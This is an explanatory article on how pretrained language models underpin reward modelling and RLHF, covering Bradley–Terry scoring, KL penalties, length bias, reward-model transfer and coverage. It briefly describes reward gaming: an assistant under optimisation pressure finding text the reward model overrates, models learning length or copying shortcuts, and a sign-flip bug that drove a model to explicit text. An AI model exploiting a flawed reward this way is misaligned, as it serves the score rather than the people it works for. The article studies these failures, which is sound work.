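# Pretrained language models as a basis for reward modelling and preference learning

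## Pretraining, reward models and human preference data

Reward modelling is a way of training an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare samples of the system's behaviour, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which sample they will prefer, and the system learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers have used it since 2022 to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. For these assistants, both the system and the reward model start as language models that have already learned to predict a very large body of mostly human text.

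That earlier stage is pretraining, and post-training is everything after it that shapes the model into an assistant. Some developers add midtraining between the two, in which the model continues predicting text but from a chosen set of documents. Pretraining has usually taken by far the most compute. Lambert (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, took 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Post-training's share of compute has grown since then.

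### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these separate predictions:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}p_\theta(x_k\mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining adjusts them so that real text becomes probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

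$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_k\mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

over the whole collection of documents. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss; if it gave 0.01, the token adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the text is true, or whether a reader would be glad to have it.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a prompt, whereas an assistant would answer it. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because questions in its training text often come in lists. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, some dated government notices and a remark about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu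 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same base model, wrote two sentences about Bush and stopped.

A suitable prompt can draw some helpful behavior from a base model without further training. Base models have to predict text by every sort of writer, so they have to model many kinds of speaker, including helpful ones, as *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) points out. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, says of the base model, "Knowledge is in there. Behavior is not," which is a little too strong.

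### The stages after pretraining

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for what follows pretraining. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from the base model GPT-3 and took three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. The model trained on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors, using the same next-token loss as before.
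2. Reward modelling. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, with no human labels, and the reward model scored them.

In fine-tuning, developers usually compute the loss only on the assistant's words. The user's words serve as context, and the model is not directly trained to produce them.

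Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 prompted with a few worked examples in 71%. So prompting alone could achieve part of the improvement, but far from all of it.

Training recipes have since grown longer. Tülu 3 used roughly a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a short round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Several recipes from 2026 train up to a dozen or so specialist models and combine their skills in a single model. Preference learning remains standard, and all of these recipes still start from a pretrained model.

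### Turning comparisons into a score

A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better response. The idea of learning behaviour from such comparisons goes back to two independent proposals in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Learning from comparisons is attractive because hand-written reward functions often reward the wrong thing. For example, one game-playing system learned to quit early to avoid negative points. People also find it much easier to make consistent comparisons than to give consistent absolute scores, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017).

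To get from comparisons to a score, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B at A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as the exponential of a reward r, the formula becomes

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

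where σ is the logistic function. Suppose response A has a reward of 1.2 and response B a reward of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the model expects people to prefer A 73% of the time. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. Only differences count, as with the Elo ratings of chess players, and a single reward has no meaning by itself.

Training then minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the collected pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 1.0 adds 0.31 to the loss, and one that it ranks wrongly by the same gap adds 1.31. The correction from each pair is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gave to the human choice (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026), so pairs that the model gets wrong or nearly ties produce the largest corrections.

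The formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared scale, which is a strong assumption about people. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on their labels predicted the choices of contractors in the training group with 72% accuracy, and those of contractors outside it with 70%. Such a reward model therefore predicts a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would. It has learned the preferences of a particular group of about 40 people, which Ouyang and colleagues distinguish from human values in general.

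A reward model is a slightly altered language model. A language model condenses the text it has read into a long list of numbers, its final hidden state, and a last layer converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Engineers replace that layer with a new one that has a single output. The altered model reads the prompt and response together, and its output at the last token is the reward. Only the new layer starts untrained, and it is tiny. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built a reward model from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and the new layer read a hidden state of only 1,280 numbers. The construction has hardly changed since. *RRC* (2026), a paper on reward models for open-ended tasks, starts from Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and trains them on 40,500 labelled examples.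 As is often the case, those Llama models had already gone through instruction tuning after pretraining.

### Optimising against the score

In reinforcement learning the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left to itself this goes wrong. The reward model learned from a limited range of text, and an assistant under pressure to score well will sooner or later find text outside that range to which the reward model gives high marks for no good reason. Developers therefore charge the assistant for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model it started from. The objective is

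$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where x is a prompt, y a response, π the assistant under training and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the assistant's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over the assistant's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The weight β sets the price, so a larger β keeps the assistant closer to where it began.

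If the assistant produces a response with a reward of 1.2 ten times as often as the reference model would, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is therefore 0.23 and the net reward is 0.97. If the assistant produced the response a million times as often, the penalty would be 1.38 and the net reward would be negative. Under this penalty, the best attainable assistant follows the reference model's distribution, reweighted towards high reward. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model without any penalty, it degenerated into producing exclamation marks and repeated adverbs.

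### Why language needed a head start

Christiano and colleagues trained their networks from random parameters, on Atari games and simulated robots. The reward model for the robots had two layers of 64 units each, which is tiny by present standards. With 700 human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour to make. The games were harder, and with 5,500 comparisons the system learned most of them to some degree but did much worse on several than systems trained on the real score.

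Several features of these tasks allowed the system to start untrained. A robot that twitches at random still drifts left or right, so the contractors, who were told to prefer the clip in which the one-legged robot moved further right, could compare clips from the first minute. The quantity to learn was also simple, since it depended on positions and speeds, and a simulator could supply millions of steps of practice without a person watching. Random behaviour was still a handicap. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) notes that when random exploration covers too little of a game, the clips look alike and the person comparing them can convey little. The paper's solution was to add human demonstrations to the comparisons, so that the system had something to imitate from the start.

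Learning a language task from human preferences is almost impossible when the network starts untrained. An untrained network with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens picks among them more or less at random, so its chance of producing any given twenty-token sentence is about one in 10^94. Many sentences would be acceptable, but far too few for the network to be likely to produce one. A contractor asked to compare two of its outputs would see two strings of random tokens and have no reason to prefer either.

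The reward model would do no better, because labels carry so little information. One comparison carries about one bit, so 5,500 of them carry less than 700 bytes. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings come to under 80 kilobytes, even if every ranking had nine entries. This count ignores whatever a network might learn from the ranked texts themselves, but it gives the scale. Nobody could learn English from a file of that size, let alone what makes an apology sincere or a medical answer reckless. The labels are enough only if the model can already distinguish such qualities and just has to learn which differences people care about.

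### Where the pretrained model enters

In this procedure, the pretrained model is the starting point for both the assistant and the reward model, the reference for the KL penalty, and a source of labels.

The assistant starts as a pretrained model, which largely determines which behaviours can be rewarded, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already produces at least occasionally. Lambert describes much of post-training as elicitation, meaning that it draws out abilities the base model already has. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers revised the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. However, he limits the claim to lighter post-training recipes and doubts that it holds for frontier models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

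The reward model usually comes from the same family of pretrained models as the assistant it scores. In InstructGPT, both came from GPT-3 models of different sizes. This is convenient, but the reward model is then not an independent check on the assistant. If pretraining left some distinction poorly represented, both models may have that weakness, and high scores would not reveal it.

The reference model for the KL penalty is seldom the raw base model. Ouyang and colleagues used their fine-tuned version of GPT-3, so the penalty preserved that version's behaviour rather than the base model's. They also mixed next-token updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which greatly reduced the model's drop in performance on public language benchmarks.

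Language models now also do much of the labelling. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model reads a prompt, two responses marked A and B, and a written principle, and its choice of response becomes the preference label. Early versions checked whether "A" or "B" was the more probable next token, so they used next-token prediction, the pretraining objective, to judge responses. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. The labelling model has usually been post-trained too, so its judgements can't be attributed entirely to pretraining.

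This heavy reliance on pretraining raises three questions. Why does learning to predict text help a model learn what people prefer? Which values does the model acquire from text that records people's cruelty as fully as their kindness? How far can anyone trust those values after further training and extensive optimisation?

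## Pretrained representations as the starting point of a reward model

A few thousand comparisons are enough to train a reward model because its pretrained network already represents many differences between texts, such as whether a paragraph is cheerful or gloomy. The labels are only needed to determine how much each difference affects the reward.

### Weighting features that already exist

Write h(x, y) for the network's final hidden state, and treat its d numbers as features of the text. The reward model's output layer has one weight for each feature, and the score is the weighted sum

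$$r(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i\,h_i(x,y)$$

With this score, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(w\cdot(h_A-h_B)\big)$$

If the rest of the network stays fixed, training a reward model is just logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states. Suppose the hidden states of cheerful texts differ from those of gloomy texts along some consistent direction. A reward model for cheerfulness is then a weight vector w that points in that direction, and the labels are needed only to find it.

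Next-token prediction tends to produce such directions. The last lines of a film review depend on whether the reviewer liked the film, so a network that represents the reviewer's opinion predicts them better. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained only to generate text learned to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. By the same reasoning, the features are probably weaker for errors that readers rarely notice, because these errors have little effect on the text that follows and representing them improves prediction less.

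The number of labels required depends mainly on d, the number of features, and much less on the pretrained model's hundreds of millions of parameters. A weighted sum of 1,280 features, as in Ziegler's GPT-2, can usually fit random labels on up to about 2,500 pairs, so in the worst case a good fit is evidence of learning only when there are more pairs than that. Most cases require fewer labels, because gradient training increases the weights fastest on features that vary a lot between texts and agree with the labels. If the desired quality is one of those features, a hundred pairs can be enough.

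Developers usually train the whole network, so the pretrained features change too. Ziegler and colleagues trained for a single pass through the labels with a very small learning rate. Whenever they retrained the reward model on newer labels, they started again from the pretrained network with a new, randomly initialized top layer.

A coding error in the same project showed how much a single direction can encode. The error reversed the sign of the reward, but the text stayed fluent because the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low. By the time the researchers woke up and noticed the problem, the model wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

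### How a reward model learns length

Suppose the hidden state has only two features, quality and length, and the labeller always picks the better response. In every pair, the better response is 1 unit higher in quality, and the two responses differ by 3 units on the length feature, because length is easy to detect in a text and the network represents it strongly. In 80 of 100 pairs, the better response is also longer, since people who know more about a question often write more.

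Both weights start at zero. With a step size of 1, each training step adds the average over all pairs of

$$(1-p)\,(h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}})$$

where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the labeller's choice. At first p is 0.5 for every pair. The weight on quality therefore rises by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the weight on length by 0.5 × (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3) = 0.9. The next steps go as follows, where a positive lead means that the model ranks the pair correctly.

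| Step | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Better response's lead when it is longer | Better response's lead when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 3.20 | −2.20 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 2.07 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 1.92 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 0.33 | 2.12 | 0.15 |

After one step the model is 80% accurate, and it misranks every pair in which the better response is shorter. It has learned to prefer the longer response, although the labeller never cared about length. The pairs it gets wrong then produce the largest corrections, and by the fourth step it ranks pairs correctly whether the better response is shorter or longer.

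The recovery depends entirely on the 20 exceptions. If the better response were longer in all 100 pairs, the weights would stay in the ratio 1 to 3. The model would predict every label correctly and still prefer a long bad answer to a short good one. Small datasets can be sufficient, but they are risky because they may contain very few exceptions.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) observed much the same sequence at scale. They trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and counted the answer with more net votes as the better one. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the higher-voted answer was longer and 57% where it was shorter. The first figure then stayed roughly level, while the second rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. The models' choices correlated with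 length more strongly than the human votes did, and this gap tended to shrink with more data and larger networks.

Labellers can also reward a shortcut themselves, and then more labels of the same sort don't help. When Ziegler and colleagues moved from style to summaries, they collected 60,000 labels, and the resulting models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. They slightly preferred an even cruder summary, the first three sentences of the source, to the models' summaries.

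Copying helps accuracy because a copied sentence usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 and 29 accurate ones from the copying models, against 6 and 6 from untuned GPT-2. They had instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying. Accuracy alone doesn't explain why labellers ranked copied sentences above human summaries, and the researchers suspected that some labellers looked for copied text because this is faster than checking facts. The copying models showed some apparent judgement by skipping greetings at the top of a post, but untuned GPT-2 skipped them too, so nothing in the experiment established that the reward model had learned more than to reward copying.

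### Learning from fewer labels

Starting from a pretrained language model might let a reward model learn from fewer labels, reach higher accuracy once labels are plentiful, or judge kinds of text that its labels never covered. The evidence is strongest for the first of these benefits.

In an early example, Ziegler and colleagues tuned a language model to continue passages from novels in a happier or more vividly descriptive way, using labellers' choices of the best of four continuations. After 5,000 choices, people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Results were about the same with 10,000 or 20,000 choices and got worse only below 5,000. The choices were noisy, since two labellers picked the same happy continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Even so, in 77% of contexts people preferred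 the happiness-tuned model's continuations to those of a model tuned against a sentiment classifier that the team had trained on Amazon reviews.

These results show that few labels are enough for a pretrained network, but not how much its features contribute, because the study includes no reward model without them. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*. They trained a network of 103 million parameters to imitate 9,875 hours of human play in *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat video game, from the images on the screen. They then fine-tuned it on 300 short recordings of players running from a starting point to one of three jump pads. The fine-tuned agent reached the three pads about equally often, but they wanted it to use only one.

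They recorded 2,400 runs by this agent, 1,000 for training reward models and 1,400 for testing them. A fixed rule supplied the preferences by ranking runs that reached the desired pad first, runs that reached another pad second, and runs that reached no pad last, with faster runs ranked higher within each group. One reward model used the agent's internal features at each moment of the run, while another of the same design used random projections of the input. The model with the agent's features was more accurate at every number of comparisons tested, and passed 90% accuracy with about 100 comparisons. The model with random projections also varied a lot from one training run to the next.

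This isolates the value of the features better than anything in Ziegler's study. However, the labels were perfectly consistent, unlike human labels, and all the runs used one simple task. Random projections are also a weak baseline. Jelley and colleagues did not try a network trained from scratch on the same comparisons, which could have developed some features of its own.

If general pretraining reduces the number of labels a reward model needs, extra pretraining on easily collected preference data might reduce it further. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic tried this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, using language models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. After ordinary pretraining, they added a stage of "preference model pre-training" on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that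 reverted suspected vandalism. They then fine-tuned the models on small datasets covering summary comparisons, a test of commonsense reasoning and five sets of ethical judgements.

With only 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the extra stage clearly improved the average accuracy of models above about one billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. This pattern fits the idea of choosing among existing features, since a small network presumably has fewer useful features and a large dataset makes up for a poorer starting point.

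The form of the data also mattered. Askell and colleagues got better transfer when they replaced the ranking of two texts with a separate label for each. From a pair in which A beat B, they made two new pairs, training the model to score "good" followed by A above "bad" followed by A, and "bad" followed by B above "good" followed by B. This raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5% on average with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2% with 5,000. Their explanation is that a model trained on rankings learns one particular order, such as that of Stack Exchange voters, and has to unlearn it when the next dataset orders texts differently. A synthetic experiment supported this. Pretraining can therefore also hinder later learning if it ties the score too closely to one ranking.

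### Accuracy when labels are plentiful

The advantage of starting from a pretrained model might disappear once there are enough labels. The first useful evidence on this came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), which trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. A larger network trained from random parameters on so few labels would more likely have overfitted, so most of the gain from size probably came from what the larger models had learned in pretraining. However, the experiment did not vary pretraining separately from size.

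In WorldPM, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on three public preference datasets of very different sizes, with and without their extra stage of Stack Exchange training. The figures below give the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent, without and then with that stage, corrected for length and formatting.

| What the model has to pick out | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
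|---|---|---|---|
| The correct program | 70.5 → 78.8 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
| The correct answer in mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| The response that human users preferred | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

In all three rows, the model with the extra stage and 7,000 pairs did better than the model with 100,000 pairs and no extra stage. The datasets also differ in source and quality, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how many labelled pairs the extra stage replaces, but the number is plainly large. With 800,000 pairs, the extra stage gave almost no advantage for programs but still added nearly four points for mathematics. On several other tests it made no difference or slightly worsened results. For instance, with the largest dataset, accuracy at choosing the less harmful response fell from 60.5% to 60.0%.

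Final accuracy therefore improves for some kinds of judgement and not for others. The models in both columns had been through ordinary pretraining, so comparing them measures only what more pretraining adds. The same is true of the work of Askell and colleagues, who report that their extra stage often raised the accuracy models eventually reached. Neither study includes a language reward model that started untrained, so the full contribution of pretraining to final accuracy remains unmeasured, though for the reasons in the previous section it must be very large.

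### Judging new kinds of text

A reward model has to score whatever the assistant writes, so its accuracy on text unlike its training pairs matters more than its accuracy on text like them. In WorldPM, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of several forums and tested it on RewardBench, a set of comparisons that covers chat, reasoning and safety. Training on Stack Exchange as a whole gave 84.4%, Reddit 77.0% and Quora 69.0%. Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, so votes on mathematical answers evidently taught the model something it could apply to ordinary conversation. This fits the idea that the labels increased the weight on features, such as correctness or relevance, that the network already used across subjects. It would be hard to explain if the labels had to build a notion of a good answer from nothing.

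This transfer has limits. As the Stack Exchange data grew to 15 million pairs, models of every size got better at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the question. On tests with a verifiable answer, such as mathematics and programming, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not generalise to any of them. On tests of people's subjective preferences, no model improved with more data. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to style: their models' scores favoured long answers less as training went on, while many human and AI judges still preferred them. After they corrected for style, the larger model outperformed the smaller one on most subjective tests, but more data still didn't help, and they leave the reason open. Perhaps voters on a technical website have different tastes from chatbot users, in which case collecting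 more of their votes would not close the gap.

An apparent gain in generalisation can also come from a shortcut that works on both the old and new data. In one experiment, Askell and colleagues replaced the worse text in each Reddit pair with text written by a language model. Reward models trained on these pairs did much better on the commonsense test, where every wrong answer is machine-written. Results were mixed on the ethics tests, which contain no machine-written text. The models had probably learned partly to recognise machine-written text.

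Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, removed human judgement from the extra stage altogether. Their method, POLAR, starts from a pretrained language model and trains it on text from a large pool of other language models. For each prompt p it takes two responses, A₁ and A₂, from one model in the pool and a third, B₁, from another. The loss is

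$$-\log\sigma\big(r(p,A_1,A_2)-r(p,A_1,B_1)\big)$$

where the first response serves as a reference and r scores how well the other matches it. The reward model thus learns to recognise when two responses come from the same source, with no notion of better or worse. A second stage uses human rankings of three responses, with the best as the reference, and teaches the model to score the second-best above the worst. Later, when POLAR scores an assistant's response, it needs a reference answer of good quality to compare it with.

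On questions about science and technology, the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR picked the response that people ranked higher 81.0% of the time, against 54.8% for the best conventional reward model. Much of this lead probably doesn't come from the extra pretraining, because the reward models were still competitive on such comparisons when Dou and colleagues left that stage out but kept the references and human rankings. POLAR's pretraining made a difference when they used the reward models to train an assistant, an open InternLM model with 8 billion parameters. The assistant's average over 20 benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 63.2 with the full 7-billion POLAR model, to 60.8 without POLAR's pretraining, and to 59.7 with neither that pretraining nor the references. With the 1.8-billion version, the average rose to 62.6, 59.5 and 57.6 respectively.

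During that training the assistant kept producing new text for the reward model to score, so the extra two or three points are decent evidence of better generalisation. They also show that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can miss what matters in use, even without very hard optimisation against the score. The approach seems to benefit from scale. In models of 50 million to one billion parameters, each doubling of size cut the error measure on new data by about 3%.

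### Which model to start from

If a reward model gets most of its features from the model it starts as, the choice of starting model should make a noticeable difference even when the labels are identical. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training reward models from several starting points on the same mixture of about 350,000 preference pairs, with training settings tuned for each. The paper's benchmark contains 1,865 prompts, most of them with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores about 25%. It covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several equally good answers.

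| Starting model | Average score | Mathematics | Safety | Several good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 54.1 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 7B, base | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction-tuned | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

The two base models had seen no preference data or assistant training before they were trained as reward models, and the resulting reward models already differed by seven points in mathematics. Alibaba's Qwen models are also strong at generating mathematics. Post-training improved both models as a basis for reward modelling, by five to eight points on average, although it added almost nothing to Llama's mathematics score and lowered Qwen's safety score. Pretraining supplies most of what a reward model needs, and post-training apparently adds some distinctions or makes them easier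 to access.

The starting model that gave reward models their highest benchmark scores did not produce the best assistant. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train the same assistant, an early 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Sound reward models built on Tülu and trained on similar prompts raised that average to about 60, whether they had scored 50 or 69 on the benchmark. Reward models built on Llama's instruction-tuned version scored higher on the benchmark, between 69 and 73, but raised the assistant's average to only 54.5 to 56.4. The same Llama reward models were nevertheless the best at picking a good response from 16 finished ones.

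Tülu 3 and the instruction-tuned Llama come from the same base model and differ only in post-training, so shared pretraining was not enough to prevent this. One possible reason is that a reward model is most reliable on the kind of text its own starting model would write, and an assistant in training soon produces large amounts of text in its own style. Reward models trained on an unfamiliar set of prompts also did worse in this role, even when they started from Tülu.

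Reward models also favour responses from language models in their own family. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses by eight language models to 977 prompts. Those built on Llama, Qwen or Tülu each ranked their own family's responses somewhat higher than the other reward models did. The preference persisted when the researchers separated the reward models by training data, so the labels cannot fully explain it. A developer who picks a starting model for its skill therefore also gets a slight preference for that family's writing, and possibly differences in values.

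## The base model as a prior over behaviour

A pretrained model supplies features for the reward model and can also serve as the reference model in the KL penalty, which pulls the assistant's responses toward those the reference model would give. The training objective has an exact solution that shows how strong this effect is. In practice the reference is usually a fine-tuned model, but the mathematics is the same for the base model, which is used as the reference below.

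### Solving the penalised objective

For one prompt x, the objective is a sum over all possible responses y:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The values in the lower part of the fraction do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), gives a proper probability distribution:

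$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best attainable assistant. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof, though the result is older than large language models. Solving the same equation for r gives a reward in terms of a model's probabilities.

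Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Trained probability at β = 1 | Trained probability at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.90 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.005 |
| Uncommon | 0.099 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Rare | 0.001 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

At β = 1, the rewards multiply the base probabilities by 1, 2.7 and 20. This gives 0.90, 0.269 and 0.020, and dividing by their sum of 1.189 gives the fourth column. The rare response has by far the highest reward but remains rare. At β = 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 55 and about 163,000, and the rare response becomes the most likely.

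When the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can thus overwhelm the prior. To become as probable as the usual response, the rare one needs a reward advantage of β times the logarithm of 900, or 6.8β. If it were ten times rarer still, it would need only 2.3β more. A large enough reward can make any response likely unless its base probability is exactly zero, and language models never give a text zero probability.

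### Reward as evidence

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this solution as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. To make the evidence a probability, they assume that rewards are never above zero and treat exp(r) as the chance that a text meets some standard, such as being inoffensive. At β = 1, the trained model is the base model conditioned on its text meeting the standard.

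Subtracting 3 from every reward makes the example fit this interpretation. The rewards 0, 1 and 3 become −3, −2 and 0, and the distribution stays the same because Z absorbs the constant. The three responses now meet the standard with probabilities of 5%, 14% and 100%. Sampling from the base model and discarding every response that fails would give the proportions in the β = 1 column. At β = 0.25, a response has to pass the same test four times in a row, since exp(r/0.25) is exp(r) to the fourth power. A small β therefore treats one reward model's score as if it were several independent scores, which is risky when the reward model makes consistent mistakes.

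Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They conclude that the penalty keeps the model's output varied and fluent. Their interpretation also separates the failure to choose a target distribution that people want from the failure to reach that target in training.

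Real training often doesn't reach the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not explain some regularities of training runs, such as expected reward rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how to use predictive models safely, adds that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence. In many runs, then, the assistant stays close to its prior partly because training is short.

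### Coverage

The formula can raise a response from 0.001 to 0.96, but a training run has to come across the response first. Coverage is the amount of probability that a base model already gives to the responses that later training is meant to bring out. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure it with a "coverage profile":

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)}\ge N\right]$$

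π is the desired distribution of responses and π̂ is the base model. The profile is the share of responses drawn from π that are at least N times less probable under π̂ than under π, so a low value means good coverage. If the only desired response is the rare one in the example, its probability under π divided by its probability under π̂ is 1/0.001 = 1,000, so the profile is 1 for N up to 1,000 and 0 for larger N.

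N corresponds to the number of attempts in best-of-N sampling, where the model writes N responses and a scorer picks the best. A response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would appear at least once in ten attempts about 1% of the time, and in a thousand attempts about 63% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage at N is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed with roughly N attempts.

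The coverage principle is that next-token prediction implicitly gives a model good coverage of whatever appears in its training text. This is plausible because the loss is logarithmic, so it becomes very large when the model gives a tiny probability to text that does occur. Coverage can also improve faster than the loss. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the model's total divergence from the data grew with the length of the sequences, but its coverage did not get worse. Within a single training run, the divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of success over many attempts. The theory assumes that the training text contains good responses at some reasonable rate, and a lower loss will not provide coverage of them if it doesn't.

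For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. The reason lies in how the training updates work. For each prompt, the algorithm samples some responses and changes the parameters in proportion to

$$\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

averaged over those responses, where b is a baseline such as their average reward. A response that never appears in the sample contributes nothing, however high its reward would have been. With eight samples per prompt, the rare response in the example has a 0.8% chance of appearing. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure and all eight samples fail, each reward equals the average and the reward term changes nothing at all.

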